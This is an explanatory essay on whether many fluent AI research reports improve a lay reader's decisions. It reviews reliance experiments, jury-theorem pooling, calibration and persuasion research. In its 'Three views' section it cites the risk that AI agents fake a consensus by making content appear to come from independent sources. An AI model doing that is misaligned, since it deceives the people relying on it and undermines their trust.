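# Does an AI system that generates many plausible reports help or hinder a non-expert's judgement?

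## What is being asked and how judgement is measured

An AI system can now search the web, read what it finds and write a long analysis with citations on almost any question. It can produce ten of these in the time a person needs to read one. An expert can check each analysis against what they already know. But most people are not experts in most of what they have to decide, and it is unclear whether the extra analyses improve or damage their judgement. Experiments on how people take advice from AI are relevant, but few have tested what happens when people receive several full-length reports.

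Suppose a town councillor has to vote on a water-treatment contract. One of the two bidders would pass the town's water through carbon filters and the other through an ion-exchange resin, and she has no training in either method. She gets ten well-written AI reports. Six conclude that the carbon plant is the better buy, three favour the resin, and the tenth concludes that nobody can choose sensibly without a fuller test of the raw water.

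A non-expert with ten AI-generated reports on which water filter to choose could use them in three ways. She could read them all as evidence, giving less weight to their verdicts than to the facts behind them, such as a pilot study in one report, the price of replacement resin in another, and a note in the tenth that the water hasn't been tested. A point that appears only once can still decide the matter. She could also count the verdicts. If six favour carbon, three favour the alternative and one abstains, she can choose carbon in a minute without knowing any chemistry. But counting works only if the reports go wrong for different reasons. If all six rest on the same manufacturer's brochure, they are worth little more than one. Finally, she could follow the report that convinces her most, but then she is relying on a single report chosen for its persuasiveness. People surely mix these methods.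 Still, an experiment in which participants see five brief verdicts mainly tests counting, and its results shouldn't be treated as evidence about careful reading.

A report here is a written analysis by an AI system that reaches a conclusion and gives reasons or sources for it. The councillor is a non-expert because she cannot judge a report's content from her own knowledge of the field. A report is plausible if it convinces her, whether or not it is true. Fluency, the ease with which a text reads, helps to convince her because people tend to take it as a sign of truth or competence. Several AI advisers answering one question, or several outputs of a single adviser, form a panel. Their errors are correlated when they make the same mistake because they share a model, data or sources. The checking cost is the time, money and skill needed to find out whether a report is right, for instance by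 hiring an engineer for a day. The councillor can also suspend judgement, that is, decline to answer because she does not know enough, though a tally of six to three makes that option easy to forget.

### How the reports come about

Developers call the systems that write such reports deep research agents. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the agent's actions to three: search the web, fetch a page, and stop. A search returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and snippets, and a fetch returns the text of one page. The agent repeats these steps until it has a pool of documents, then writes the report from the question and those documents. Commercial and open-source systems differ in speed and citation style, but *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to the field, describes them as converging on the same cycle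 of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising.

In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a version of the loop to compare seven language models on equal terms, so its workings are public. A planner splits the question into exactly three research tasks, which run at the same time. Each task allows at most three searches and twelve page openings, and produces short notes. The system then checks once for an important gap in the notes and, if it finds one, runs a single extra task. Finally, the model writes the report from the original question and all the notes.

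Agents can make many errors while preparing a report, and few of them show in the finished text. Yu and colleagues describe agents that overlook contradictions between sources and rely on whichever source they found early, fill gaps with claims the retrieved pages do not support, or drift away from the question. The councillor who reads about one pilot study cannot tell that the agent opened and ignored a contrary study. Omission is also common. When Huang and colleagues compared the reports written by seven models with the material those models had retrieved, 47 per cent of the points fully covered in the material were not fully covered in the reports.

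Reports on the same question also leave out different things. Two of the agents that Huang and colleagues tested had nearly equal coverage scores on the history of the temperance movement, 39 and 42 per cent, but focused on different parts of it. This is a reason to want a second report, though a limited one, because the scores measure how much of a topic a report covers, and a report can cover a lot and still make the wrong recommendation.

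Huang and colleagues ran 16 agents on 144 questions. Depending on the agent, the average report ran from about 630 to almost 9,000 words, and the average cost of model calls ranged from about one cent to $2.13. One report from each agent cost $7.43 in total and came to nearly 48,000 words. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) estimates from 190 studies that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that rate, reading all 16 reports would take about three hours and twenty minutes, before the reader has opened any sources. Another report is cheap because it needs only computation. Nobody has to visit the waterworks or wait for the previous report, so many reports can be generated at once, but the councillor has to read them one at a time.

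### The usual experiment

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace the standard design to psychological research on advice that predates AI advisors. In this design, a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. Usually the participant answers a question, sees the advice, and answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and found such a multi-step procedure in 20 of them. Twenty also used lay people or crowd workers, which Raees and Papangelis regard as a limitation. It is only partly a limitation for the councillor's problem, because she is a lay reader too, but she has a stake in the answer that a crowd worker lacks.

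*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports a recent experiment of this type, which tested panels of AI advisers on 348 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing platform. Each participant judged 50 cases of one kind: whether an American in 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. Participants read a short profile, made a prediction and rated their confidence from 0 to 6. They then saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each giving a prediction and a brief explanation. After a check that they had read the advice, they gave a final prediction and confidence rating. Tsuchiya and Baba picked AIs that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, or 70 per cent. In the part of the study that varied the number of AIs, participants averaged 64 per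 cent unaided. Reading brief advice from up to five AIs is very different from reading ten reports.

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of final answers that are right. Researchers also measure how people change their answers after seeing advice. The switch fraction is how often people abandon their first answer for the advised one. When the answer is a number, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. If the councillor first guesses that the plant will cost $4 million, reads an estimate of $6 million and settles on $5 million, the weight is 0.5.

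Neither measure of change shows whether moving was wise. For that the experimenter needs to know when the advice was right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with market listings in Germany, gives names to the four possible outcomes:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence (overreliance) |
| The person overrides it | Detrimental override (underreliance) | Corrective override |

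*From Text to Trust* (2025) measures overreliance as the share of wrong AI advice that a person follows, and underreliance as the share of right AI advice that the person rejects.

Readers with the same accuracy can differ widely in these fractions. Suppose an AI is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A reader who follows it every time scores 70, with overreliance of 100 per cent and underreliance of zero. Another reader follows the AI on 50 of the 70 questions where it is right and overrides it on 20 of the 30 where it is wrong. She also scores 70, but her overreliance is 33 per cent and her underreliance 29 per cent. Only the second reader is using any judgement of her own, and it gains her as many correct answers as it loses. Accuracy is nevertheless the most common measure in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, appearing in 16 of the 22.

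The table counts people as overreliant if they were wrong to begin with, saw wrong advice and stayed wrong, although the advice may have changed nothing. About half the studies in the review therefore use only cases where the person's first answer and the advice differ. They measure how often people who were wrong switched to right advice, and how often people who were right kept their answer despite wrong advice. In Tsuchiya and Baba's income task with a single AI, the averages were 59 and 49 per cent. People who were right therefore switched to wrong advice 51 per cent of the time, so people did not discriminate much between right and wrong advice.

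When there are several advisers, researchers must also decide what counts as relying on them, because the advisers may disagree. Tsuchiya and Baba define reliance on a panel as following its majority. Some participants said they did this, and one wrote, "When thinking in terms of majority voting, I decided to change my opinion." But a participant who read all five explanations and sided with a lone dissenter for a good reason would score as not relying on the panel at all. The definition suits a study of conformity but would miss what a careful reader does with the tenth water report.

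Judgement is harder to measure when people are given long text. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the usual measures assume a known right answer and advice that a person can accept or reject, whereas someone may accept a report's facts and reject its recommendation. They suggest planting errors in the text, comparing how often people rely on it with how often it is correct, and recording whether people click through to the sources. Until more researchers do this with full reports, most of the numbers will come from studies of short answers and brief advice, and applying them to ten long reports will require inference.

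### Being right and knowing how often

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) defines it so that a perfectly calibrated person who reports 70 per cent confidence across a set of judgements is right on about 70 per cent of them. Someone who is 90 per cent confident on each of 100 questions is overconfident by 20 points if they get 70 right, and underconfident by 5 points if they get 95 right.

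Averages can hide poor calibration. A reader might be 50 per cent confident on 50 questions and get 40 of them right, then 90 per cent confident on another 50 and get 30 right. Her average confidence and her accuracy are both 70 per cent, but she is wrong more often on the questions she is more confident about. So it matters whether a study compares overall averages or looks at each level of confidence separately, and what scale it uses. In Tsuchiya and Baba's dating task with one AI, mean confidence rose from 3.50 to 3.81 after the advice. But a 0-to-6 rating doesn't correspond to a fixed percentage of right answers, so the rise alone cannot show that anyone became overconfident.

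A related quantity, the calibration gap, is the difference between readers' confidence that a model's answers are correct and the probability the model assigns to their being correct. If readers are 85 per cent confident in answers to which the model assigns a probability of 60 per cent, the gap is 25 percentage points.

Accuracy and calibration can move in opposite directions. Suppose the councillor, without any reports, would be right on 60 of 100 decisions with an average confidence of 65 per cent. With ten reports on each decision, she is right on 70, but her confidence rises to 90 per cent. She makes ten fewer mistakes, but her overconfidence grows from 5 points to 20. Suppose instead that the reports conflict so badly that she is still right on only 60, but her confidence falls to 61 per cent. Her decisions are no better than they were without reports, but she has a much more accurate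 idea of how good they are. "Help" can therefore mean improving accuracy or improving calibration, and anyone who asks whether reports help should say which they mean. Calibration matters because it can change what she does. At 90 per cent confidence she signs the contract, while at 61 she may well pay for the water test first.

There is some evidence that people can perform better with AI and still misjudge how well they did. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test. According to Koch's summary, they scored about 3 points above a comparison norm and overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. These figures alone do not show that AI caused the overestimate, since people without AI overestimate themselves too.

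*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) also found that advice raised accuracy, but people who were more confident in themselves still tended to do better, and seeing the advice did not change that relationship. This is compatible with the previous study's finding, despite the apparent conflict, because more confident people can still be more accurate even if everyone's confidence is 20 points too high. The two studies use "calibration" for different things. The previous study compared people's estimates with their actual scores, while this one tested whether confidence and performance rise together. Both examined AI help on particular tasks, and neither tested how seeing many competing reports affects confidence.

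### Three views

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes both benefits and risks of AI agents. An agent could help a lay person facing a specialist by explaining the jargon and suggesting awkward questions to ask. But the volume of AI-generated information may exceed people's capacity to verify it, and agents might create a false consensus by producing content that falsely seems to come from several independent sources. These are arguments about what could happen, and no experiment compares the benefits with the risks. People who accept that both are possible can still disagree about which to expect.

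On one view, more reports help, because each contains facts and objections that the others missed, and separate errors tend to cancel when a reader pools the reports. On another, many fluent reports mislead readers, because polish and repetition raise confidence faster than accuracy. A third view is that many candidate answers are valuable to a reader who can easily find out which is right, but otherwise of little use or even harmful.

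Much of the disagreement is about facts that experiments can test. If the same system wrote all six reports in favour of carbon, how much did the sixth add? Can the councillor tell which reports are wrong by reading them, and if she checks one, will she correct the error or persuade herself that there isn't one? A town may have one engineer and hundreds of reports, so it matters what happens when nobody can check most of them. How the reports are presented to her may also matter, for example as one case for each bidder or with a stated probability. Someone who trusts pooling needs the sixth report to add something new, while someone who relies mainly on checking doesn't, provided that checks are feasible and people do them well.

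## The view that more reports help

People who expect more reports to help make a mathematical argument and an experimental one. Under certain conditions, a majority of fallible advisers is right more often than any one of them. And in experiments, people with AI help usually do better than people without it. Almost all of these experiments tested a single AI, so the case for many reports assumes that several advisers will help more than one does.

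### Pooling

The mathematical argument goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published a theorem about majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. An odd number of voters, n, choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each votes correctly with the same probability p, which is above one half (the competence condition). Their votes are also independent, so that learning that one voter is right reveals nothing about the others. The majority then becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its reliability approaches certainty. The probability that it is right is

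P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where k is the number of correct votes and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Take AI advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. A majority of three is right if all of them are right (0.7³, or 34.3 per cent) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1 per cent), which makes 78.4 per cent. Five advisers reach 83.7 per cent. The same formula gives these figures for stronger and weaker advisers:

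| Number of advisers | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 35.2% | 64.8% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 68.3% | 83.7% |
| 7 | 29.0% | 71.0% | 87.4% |
| 9 | 26.7% | 73.3% | 90.1% |

Two extra advisers change the result only when the existing majority has a margin of one vote and both newcomers vote against it. With three advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong by one vote in 18.9 per cent of cases and right by one vote in 44.1 per cent. Both newcomers are right 49 per cent of the time and both are wrong 9 per cent of the time. Adding them therefore corrects the result in 9.3 per cent of all cases and spoils it in 4.0 per cent, which raises the majority's accuracy from 78.4 to 83.7 per cent. If each adviser is wrong more often than right, every extra pair makes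 the majority less accurate.

Six of the councillor's ten reports favoured carbon, three favoured the other filter, and one favoured neither. A believer in pooling would still trust the majority. Suppose the councillor had no prior reason to prefer either filter, the nine verdicts were independent, and each had a 70 per cent chance of being right. The odds in favour of carbon are then (0.7/0.3)³, or about 13 to 1, which means carbon is the right choice with a probability of 93 per cent. The exponent is the margin of three, so a vote of 103 to 100 would give the same odds.

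A good panel of advisers should also normally disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a user would see a split with at least two advisers on each side. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet such a split appears in about 61 per cent of cases. By their formula, ten advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time would split this way in 85 per cent of cases. If advisers are right less than 80 per cent of the time, a large enough panel is more likely to be split than to have a right majority. At 70 per cent, this is true of panels of 14 or more. A councillor who rejects her ten reports because they disagree would, by the same rule, reject most good panels. She should still be less confident when the margin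 is narrow. When 14 advisers at 70 per cent divide eight to six, Sasahara and colleagues put the chance that the majority is right at 84.5 per cent, compared with 93.8 per cent before anyone sees the vote.

All of this depends on voters being both competent and independent, which is hard to achieve. Voters who never talk to each other can still make the same mistake because they saw the same evidence. Considering only cases with the same shared evidence might remove this dependence, but when that evidence is misleading, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, so competence fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the two assumptions are almost never justified at once.

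Suppose each report has an 80 per cent chance of being right on the 80 per cent of questions where the published material is sound, and a 30 per cent chance on the other 20 per cent, where the material is misleading. Each report is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but a majority of nine is right about 80 per cent of the time instead of 90, and adding more reports will not raise that much. The version of the theorem recommended in the encyclopedia allows for this, because it assumes only that voters tend towards competence, meaning that their chance of being right exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Under that assumption, larger groups still do better than smaller ones but never become infallible.

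The theorem also treats each report as only a vote, which makes the case for more reports look weaker than it is. A reader who weighs the facts behind the reports' conclusions can be right more often than the majority, but experiments are needed to show whether people do this.

### What AI help does for accuracy

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine experiments on people working with generative AI. Their October 2026 update covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70 per cent of people without it. The gain was larger where the AI alone did better than the person alone, which is encouraging for non-experts, though crowd workers gained less than other participants. The average combines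 accuracy with outcomes such as speed and creative quality, and small studies may have inflated it. Even so, the true average effect seems very unlikely to be zero.

The gains can be large when people do poorly on their own. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each tried ten hard visual puzzles, which involved finding the missing panel of a pattern. The 20 who worked alone got 24.6 per cent right. The others saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heat map of the picture or the AI's probability for each option. Those four groups averaged between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, with no significant differences between them.

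The experimenters chose puzzles so that the AI was right on exactly six out of ten. A participant who copied every answer would have scored 60 per cent, and only the group that saw the AI's probabilities averaged more, at 60.5 per cent. They found the right answer to 37.5 per cent of the puzzles the AI got wrong, which gained them 1.5 puzzles out of ten, but they also rejected about a quarter of its right answers, which lost them 1.45. Their own judgement therefore added almost nothing to their score. People who read written explanations found the right answer to only 16 per cent of the puzzles the AI got wrong.

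Cohen and colleagues found stronger support for the view using logic questions from the American law-school admission test. They again set the AI's accuracy at 60 per cent, and 80 people answered ten questions each. Those who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5 per cent, and those who also saw an expert's explanation scored 55.5 per cent. Those who read the AI's own explanation scored 72.5 per cent, which was higher than the AI's own score. They accepted 89 per cent of its right answers and corrected almost half of its wrong ones. This is the best evidence here that an AI's reasons can help a reader more than its answer does. However, each group had only 20 people, and a logic question contains everything needed to test the reasoning, unlike a claim about resin life, which the councillor cannot test by rereading the paragraph it appears in.

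Forecasting is closer to her position, because nobody can look up the answer yet. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people in November 2023 to forecast six numbers for the end of the year or the month of December, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean. Two groups could each chat with an assistant running on GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model. The researchers told one assistant to reason like a "superforecaster", an unusually accurate human forecaster, by starting from how often similar things had happened, weighing the arguments on both sides and stating the uncertainty. They told the other to be overconfident and ignore past frequencies. The remaining participants had an older, weaker model that was told not to forecast.

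People's errors were 24 per cent smaller than the control group's with the good assistant and 28 per cent smaller with the deliberately bad one, a difference that was not significant. This is surprising because the bad assistant's own forecasts were bad. When the researchers asked it the migration question directly, its answer was almost six times the true number, while the good assistant's was 20 per cent too high.

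Much of the puzzle comes from one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. The good assistant's forecast was 49 per cent too low, and the people who used it did slightly worse than the control group. Without that question, errors fell by 41 per cent with the good assistant and 29 per cent with the bad one. So the quality of the advice mattered, but even poor advice helped, probably because many people have no idea how large such numbers are. Some raw guesses were so extreme that Schoenegger and colleagues had to limit the influence of the top and bottom 5 per cent in every group. An adviser who is wrong by a factor of six is useful to someone who is wrong by a factor of a hundred. There is less reason to expect this benefit in a choice between two filters, where there is no such wild guess to avoid. The control group also saw no AI forecasts, so the trial cannot separate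 the value of good reasoning from the value of seeing any number at all.

The better and worse halves of the sample gained about equally, although weaker forecasters had been expected to gain most. The researchers also pooled each group's forecasts by taking the median. Without the Bitcoin question, the pooled error was 0.11 with the good assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the bad assistant. The bad assistant's users were therefore less accurate than the control group when pooled, although they were more accurate individually. This is probably because the control group's mistakes fell on both sides of the truth and partly cancelled, while the assistant pushed its users in the same direction. However, the bad assistant's users had the best pooled forecast when the Bitcoin question was included, and six questions are too few to show whether the bad assistant makes pooled forecasts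 worse.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) is a smaller study that used newer models and a harder standard. It compared people in Berkeley with four language models on 30 live questions from Polymarket, where people bet real money on future events. Ming measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 25. The 35 people without AI averaged 14.7, and the four models working alone averaged 5.5.

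Among the 42 people with AI, scores varied with how they used it. The 24 who mostly adopted the model's answer averaged 10.4, better than people alone but worse than the models. Nine used the model to check a guess they had already made and averaged 31.7, worse than if they had answered 50 per cent to everything. Another nine went back and forth with the model, considering what might change the outcome while it supplied the data. They averaged 3.8, close to the market's 3.5. Overall, the 42 averaged about 13.6, hardly better than the people without AI. Ming sorted participants into these types after the fact and presents the study as a pilot, so it doesn't establish that telling people to go back and forth with the model would produce scores of 3.8. It does show that a modest average gain can hide both very good and very bad uses of the same help.

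### Better than alone, worse than the AI

In many of these results, people with AI did better than people without it, but often no better than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found the same pattern in 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the human or the AI. The 2026 update, which covers almost entirely different studies, puts the shortfall at 0.35, although only 171 of its comparisons include the AI's performance alone.

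The shortfall depends on who is better to begin with. When the AI alone beat the human alone, the pair did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI. When the human was better, the pair did 0.46 better than the human. The 2024 paper illustrates this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time both in spotting fake hotel reviews and in identifying birds. People judging the reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, while people identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. If so, a non-expert is, almost by definition, in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews, who did better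 with the AI's advice but lost part of that gain through their own corrections.

How much this counts against the reports depends on the alternative. For someone deciding whether to read AI reports at all, the alternative is judging unaided, and the reports help compared with that. But the councillor could also vote for whatever the reports recommend without thinking about it further, and in the experiments where the AI was stronger, that would have done better on average than weighing its advice herself. The meta-analyses are therefore consistent with the claim that reports help, but they undermine the assumption that reports help because readers evaluate them well.

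A trial with medical questions casts doubt on whether chatbots help people do better than they would without them. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of a medical situation and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. Some were randomly assigned to use one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. Working alone, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same chatbots named one in less than 34.5 per cent of cases, which was no better than the control group.

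Much of the loss happened in the conversation. People left out important symptoms and did not always pick up the chatbot's correct suggestions. A finished report avoids part of this problem because the reader doesn't need to ask the right follow-up question, but it doesn't help if the problem is badly described. If the councillor forgets to mention that her town's water is unusually high in organic matter, all ten reports will analyse the wrong kind of water, and their agreement will be little reason to trust them. The trial also shows that an AI's accuracy can be a very poor guide to the accuracy of the people who use it, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about a reader's decision from Condorcet's formula.

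### How deferring can look like judging

In one well-known experiment, non-experts using an AI clearly did better than either the AI or the non-experts did alone. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could supervise a model that knew more than they did. Some participants answered multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) and could question an unreliable chatbot for as long as they liked. Others, in a task called QuALITY, had five minutes to answer questions about a story of around 5,000 words, too long to read in that time, and could ask the chatbot about it.

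| | People alone | Model alone (range by method) | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 57% | 57–66% | 75% |
| Timed reading (QuALITY) | 49% | 59–67% | 77% |

Accuracy rose further, to 78 per cent on the exam questions and 86 per cent on the stories, when Bowman and colleagues combined the four participants' answers on each task, weighting each answer by the person's confidence. Condorcet would have predicted this gain, although the study pooled people's answers rather than reports. Confidence also rose. On the exam questions it went from 54 to 80 per cent, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels doubled from 6 to 12 points. On the stories that gap shrank from 17 points to 7.

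Each task had only five participants, and the researchers left out the best of them because that person, working alone, beat the model. The others saw the correct answer after every question, which let them learn when to trust the chatbot. The councillor will get no such feedback until the plant is running, and may not get it even then.

It is also unclear how the participants reached their answers. Several described cross-examining the chatbot, for instance by asking about each answer option in a fresh conversation and watching for contradictions. But in the transcripts, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026, *Confirmation Bias*) found that longer questioning was associated with worse answers. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger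 model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and gone with the model on the rest.

A person can outscore both the model and her unaided self without detecting any errors, by answering the questions she knows and copying the model on the rest. Suppose she knows the answers to 43 out of 100 four-option questions. If she guesses the other 57, she gets about 14 right by luck and scores 57, the same as the unaided participants. If she instead copies the model on those 57, and it is right 57 per cent of the time on them too, she gets 32 or 33 right and scores between 75 and 76. The aided participants scored 75.4. She can do this without looking at the model's reasoning, as long as she knows which questions she can answer herself and the model does better than her guesses on the rest.

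The close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model will usually do worse on the questions that people find hard, and people sometimes only think they know an answer. The pattern in the transcripts could also arise because hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, even if the questioning helps. And the rule cannot explain the story task, where nobody knew the answers in advance and the length of the conversation made no difference, yet people still beat the model by at least ten points. Some said they had checked the chatbot's answers by asking for a quotation and then searching for it in the story, which took only seconds.

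The rule also helps to explain why combinations do worse when the AI is strong. Suppose the same person is right on 90 per cent of the 43 questions she believes she knows. If the model is right on 60 per cent of all questions, using her own answers for those 43 adds about 13 correct answers. If the model is right on 95 per cent, she loses about two. The models in most of these experiments are far weaker than those available at the end of 2026, so a non-expert's own knowledge now adds less and her misplaced confidence does more harm.

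In the longer, 2025 version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues tested how people manage without relevant knowledge. They gave 192 people questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after talking to a chatbot. They were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 71 per cent afterwards. The model, asked directly, was right 75 per cent of the time, so people would have done better by copying its answers.

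However, they did not follow it blindly. The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and people reached the right answer in 72 of them. In 20 of those 72, the chatbot had argued for the right answer during the conversation, and in 40 of them, people had noticed it contradict itself, pieced the right answer together from its replies, or both. But people also gave the wrong answer in roughly 100 cases where the model's direct answer was right. In a later experiment by the same team, where 106 people could research the answers online, participants became more confident in both the AI's right answers and its wrong ones.

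Someone who thinks that more reports help can accept nearly all of this. People who are poor judges of individual reports can still count how many support each answer and defer to the majority. Suppose each report is right 70 per cent of the time. A councillor who knows nothing about filters and follows one report will also be right 70 per cent of the time. If she follows the majority of ten, and tosses a coin when they tie, Condorcet's formula gives her 90 per cent. But the formula assumes that the reports' mistakes are independent, which may not be true if she ordered all ten from the same system.

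## The view that fluent reports in quantity mislead

Pooling treats the ten reports as ten votes. The councillor will probably read some of them, though, and people who distrust fluent reports worry about how this will affect her judgement. She cannot tell whether a claim about resin life is true, so she judges a report by what she can see, such as how easily it reads, how long it is and how many arguments it gives. An AI system can provide all of these with little effort, whether its conclusion is right or wrong. If she relies on them, each report will make her more confident but no more accurate.

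### Judging by length and ease

The psychology behind this worry includes a rule of thumb that makes long messages more persuasive than short ones, which Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) describe in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*. They cite a 1984 experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, in which people who seemed to follow such rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. Wood and colleagues would expect these readers to hardly notice whether the arguments are good, because that requires reading the content carefully.

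Petty and Cacioppo's other readers were students who believed that the new final exam proposed in the message would apply to them. Nine good arguments persuaded these students more than three good ones, but nine bad arguments persuaded them less than three bad ones. In Petty and Cacioppo's theory, weighing arguments takes both motivation and ability. The students had both, because the exam would affect them and they knew enough about exams to recognise a bad argument for one. The councillor has the motivation, since she has a stake in the water plant, but she lacks the ability to weigh arguments about it.

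Readers used to be able to judge a report fairly well by the quality of its prose. A consultant who could write forty clear pages on ion exchange had probably learned something about it first, so clear writing was some evidence of knowledge. AI systems have weakened that link, because they write as smoothly about a pilot study they have misread as about one they have understood. When all ten reports read well, fluency can't help the councillor choose between them, but it can still make them all look competent.

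### More information and more confidence

Several experiments on judgement suggest that extra material often makes people more confident but little more accurate, so being swayed by quantity may do harm. Oskamp (1965), in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, gave 32 psychologists and students the life history of a young man in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and stated their confidence. Between the first instalment and the last, their accuracy rose only from 26 to 28 per cent (guessing would have scored 20), while their confidence rose from 33 to 53 per cent.

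The psychologist Paul Slovic found much the same among people who predict horse races professionally or as a serious hobby. *Study of Horse Handicappers*, a blog post by Big Al (2020), quotes at length from Slovic's 1973 paper on the experiment. Eight expert handicappers chose, from 88 facts about past performance, the 5, 10, 20 and 40 they would most want for judging a race. On average they predicted as well with five facts as with 40. Three of them got worse with more information, two got better and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident. Slovic also had them judge races twice. The more information they had, the more their second ranking differed from their first, which suggests that they had no settled way of using the extra facts.

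Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, report three studies in which additional information raised confidence more than accuracy. They suggest that people do not allow for the limits on how much information they can use. Forty facts would justify more confidence than five if a person combined them well, and people seem to assume that they do. Extra knowledge can even make judgements worse. In a betting experiment in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), sports fans won less money when they knew the teams' names, yet still believed that the names helped them. Intelligence agencies have the same problem. *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, questions the assumption that analysts go wrong mainly because they know too little.

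More information has sometimes made people less overconfident. When they had to give a range for an unknown quantity instead of a single answer, they widened their ranges while their predictions improved. The councillor also differs from Slovic's handicappers, who knew racing well and had already chosen the five best facts, so the other 35 were of little extra use. She starts out knowing almost nothing and could learn a great deal from her first report. The racetrack result is a better guide to her seventh or eighth, when she has met most of the main considerations and is mostly accumulating detail.

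### What an AI's explanation does to its reader

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can judge an AI's answer from its explanation. For each question, they recorded the probability that the model gave to its own answer. They then showed people the model's explanation, but not the probability, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, models from 2022 and 2023, answered multiple-choice exam questions, while a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right on only 50 to 63 per cent of them.

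In the first experiment, 122 people each judged 40 answers with the models' ordinary explanations. Steyvers and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels, both for the readers and for the models' own probabilities. With all three models, the readers' gap was much larger than the model's. On the exam questions, it came mainly from overconfidence, since many people gave high ratings to answers that were right only about half the time. The gap was no smaller for people who thought they knew the topic. With GPT-3.5's answers, it was about 29 points both for people who expected to do well on a topic and for those who did not.

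Readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time. Readers' confidence ratings were higher for the right answer only 59 or 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The models' probabilities therefore contained usable information about their reliability that the explanations did not convey to readers.

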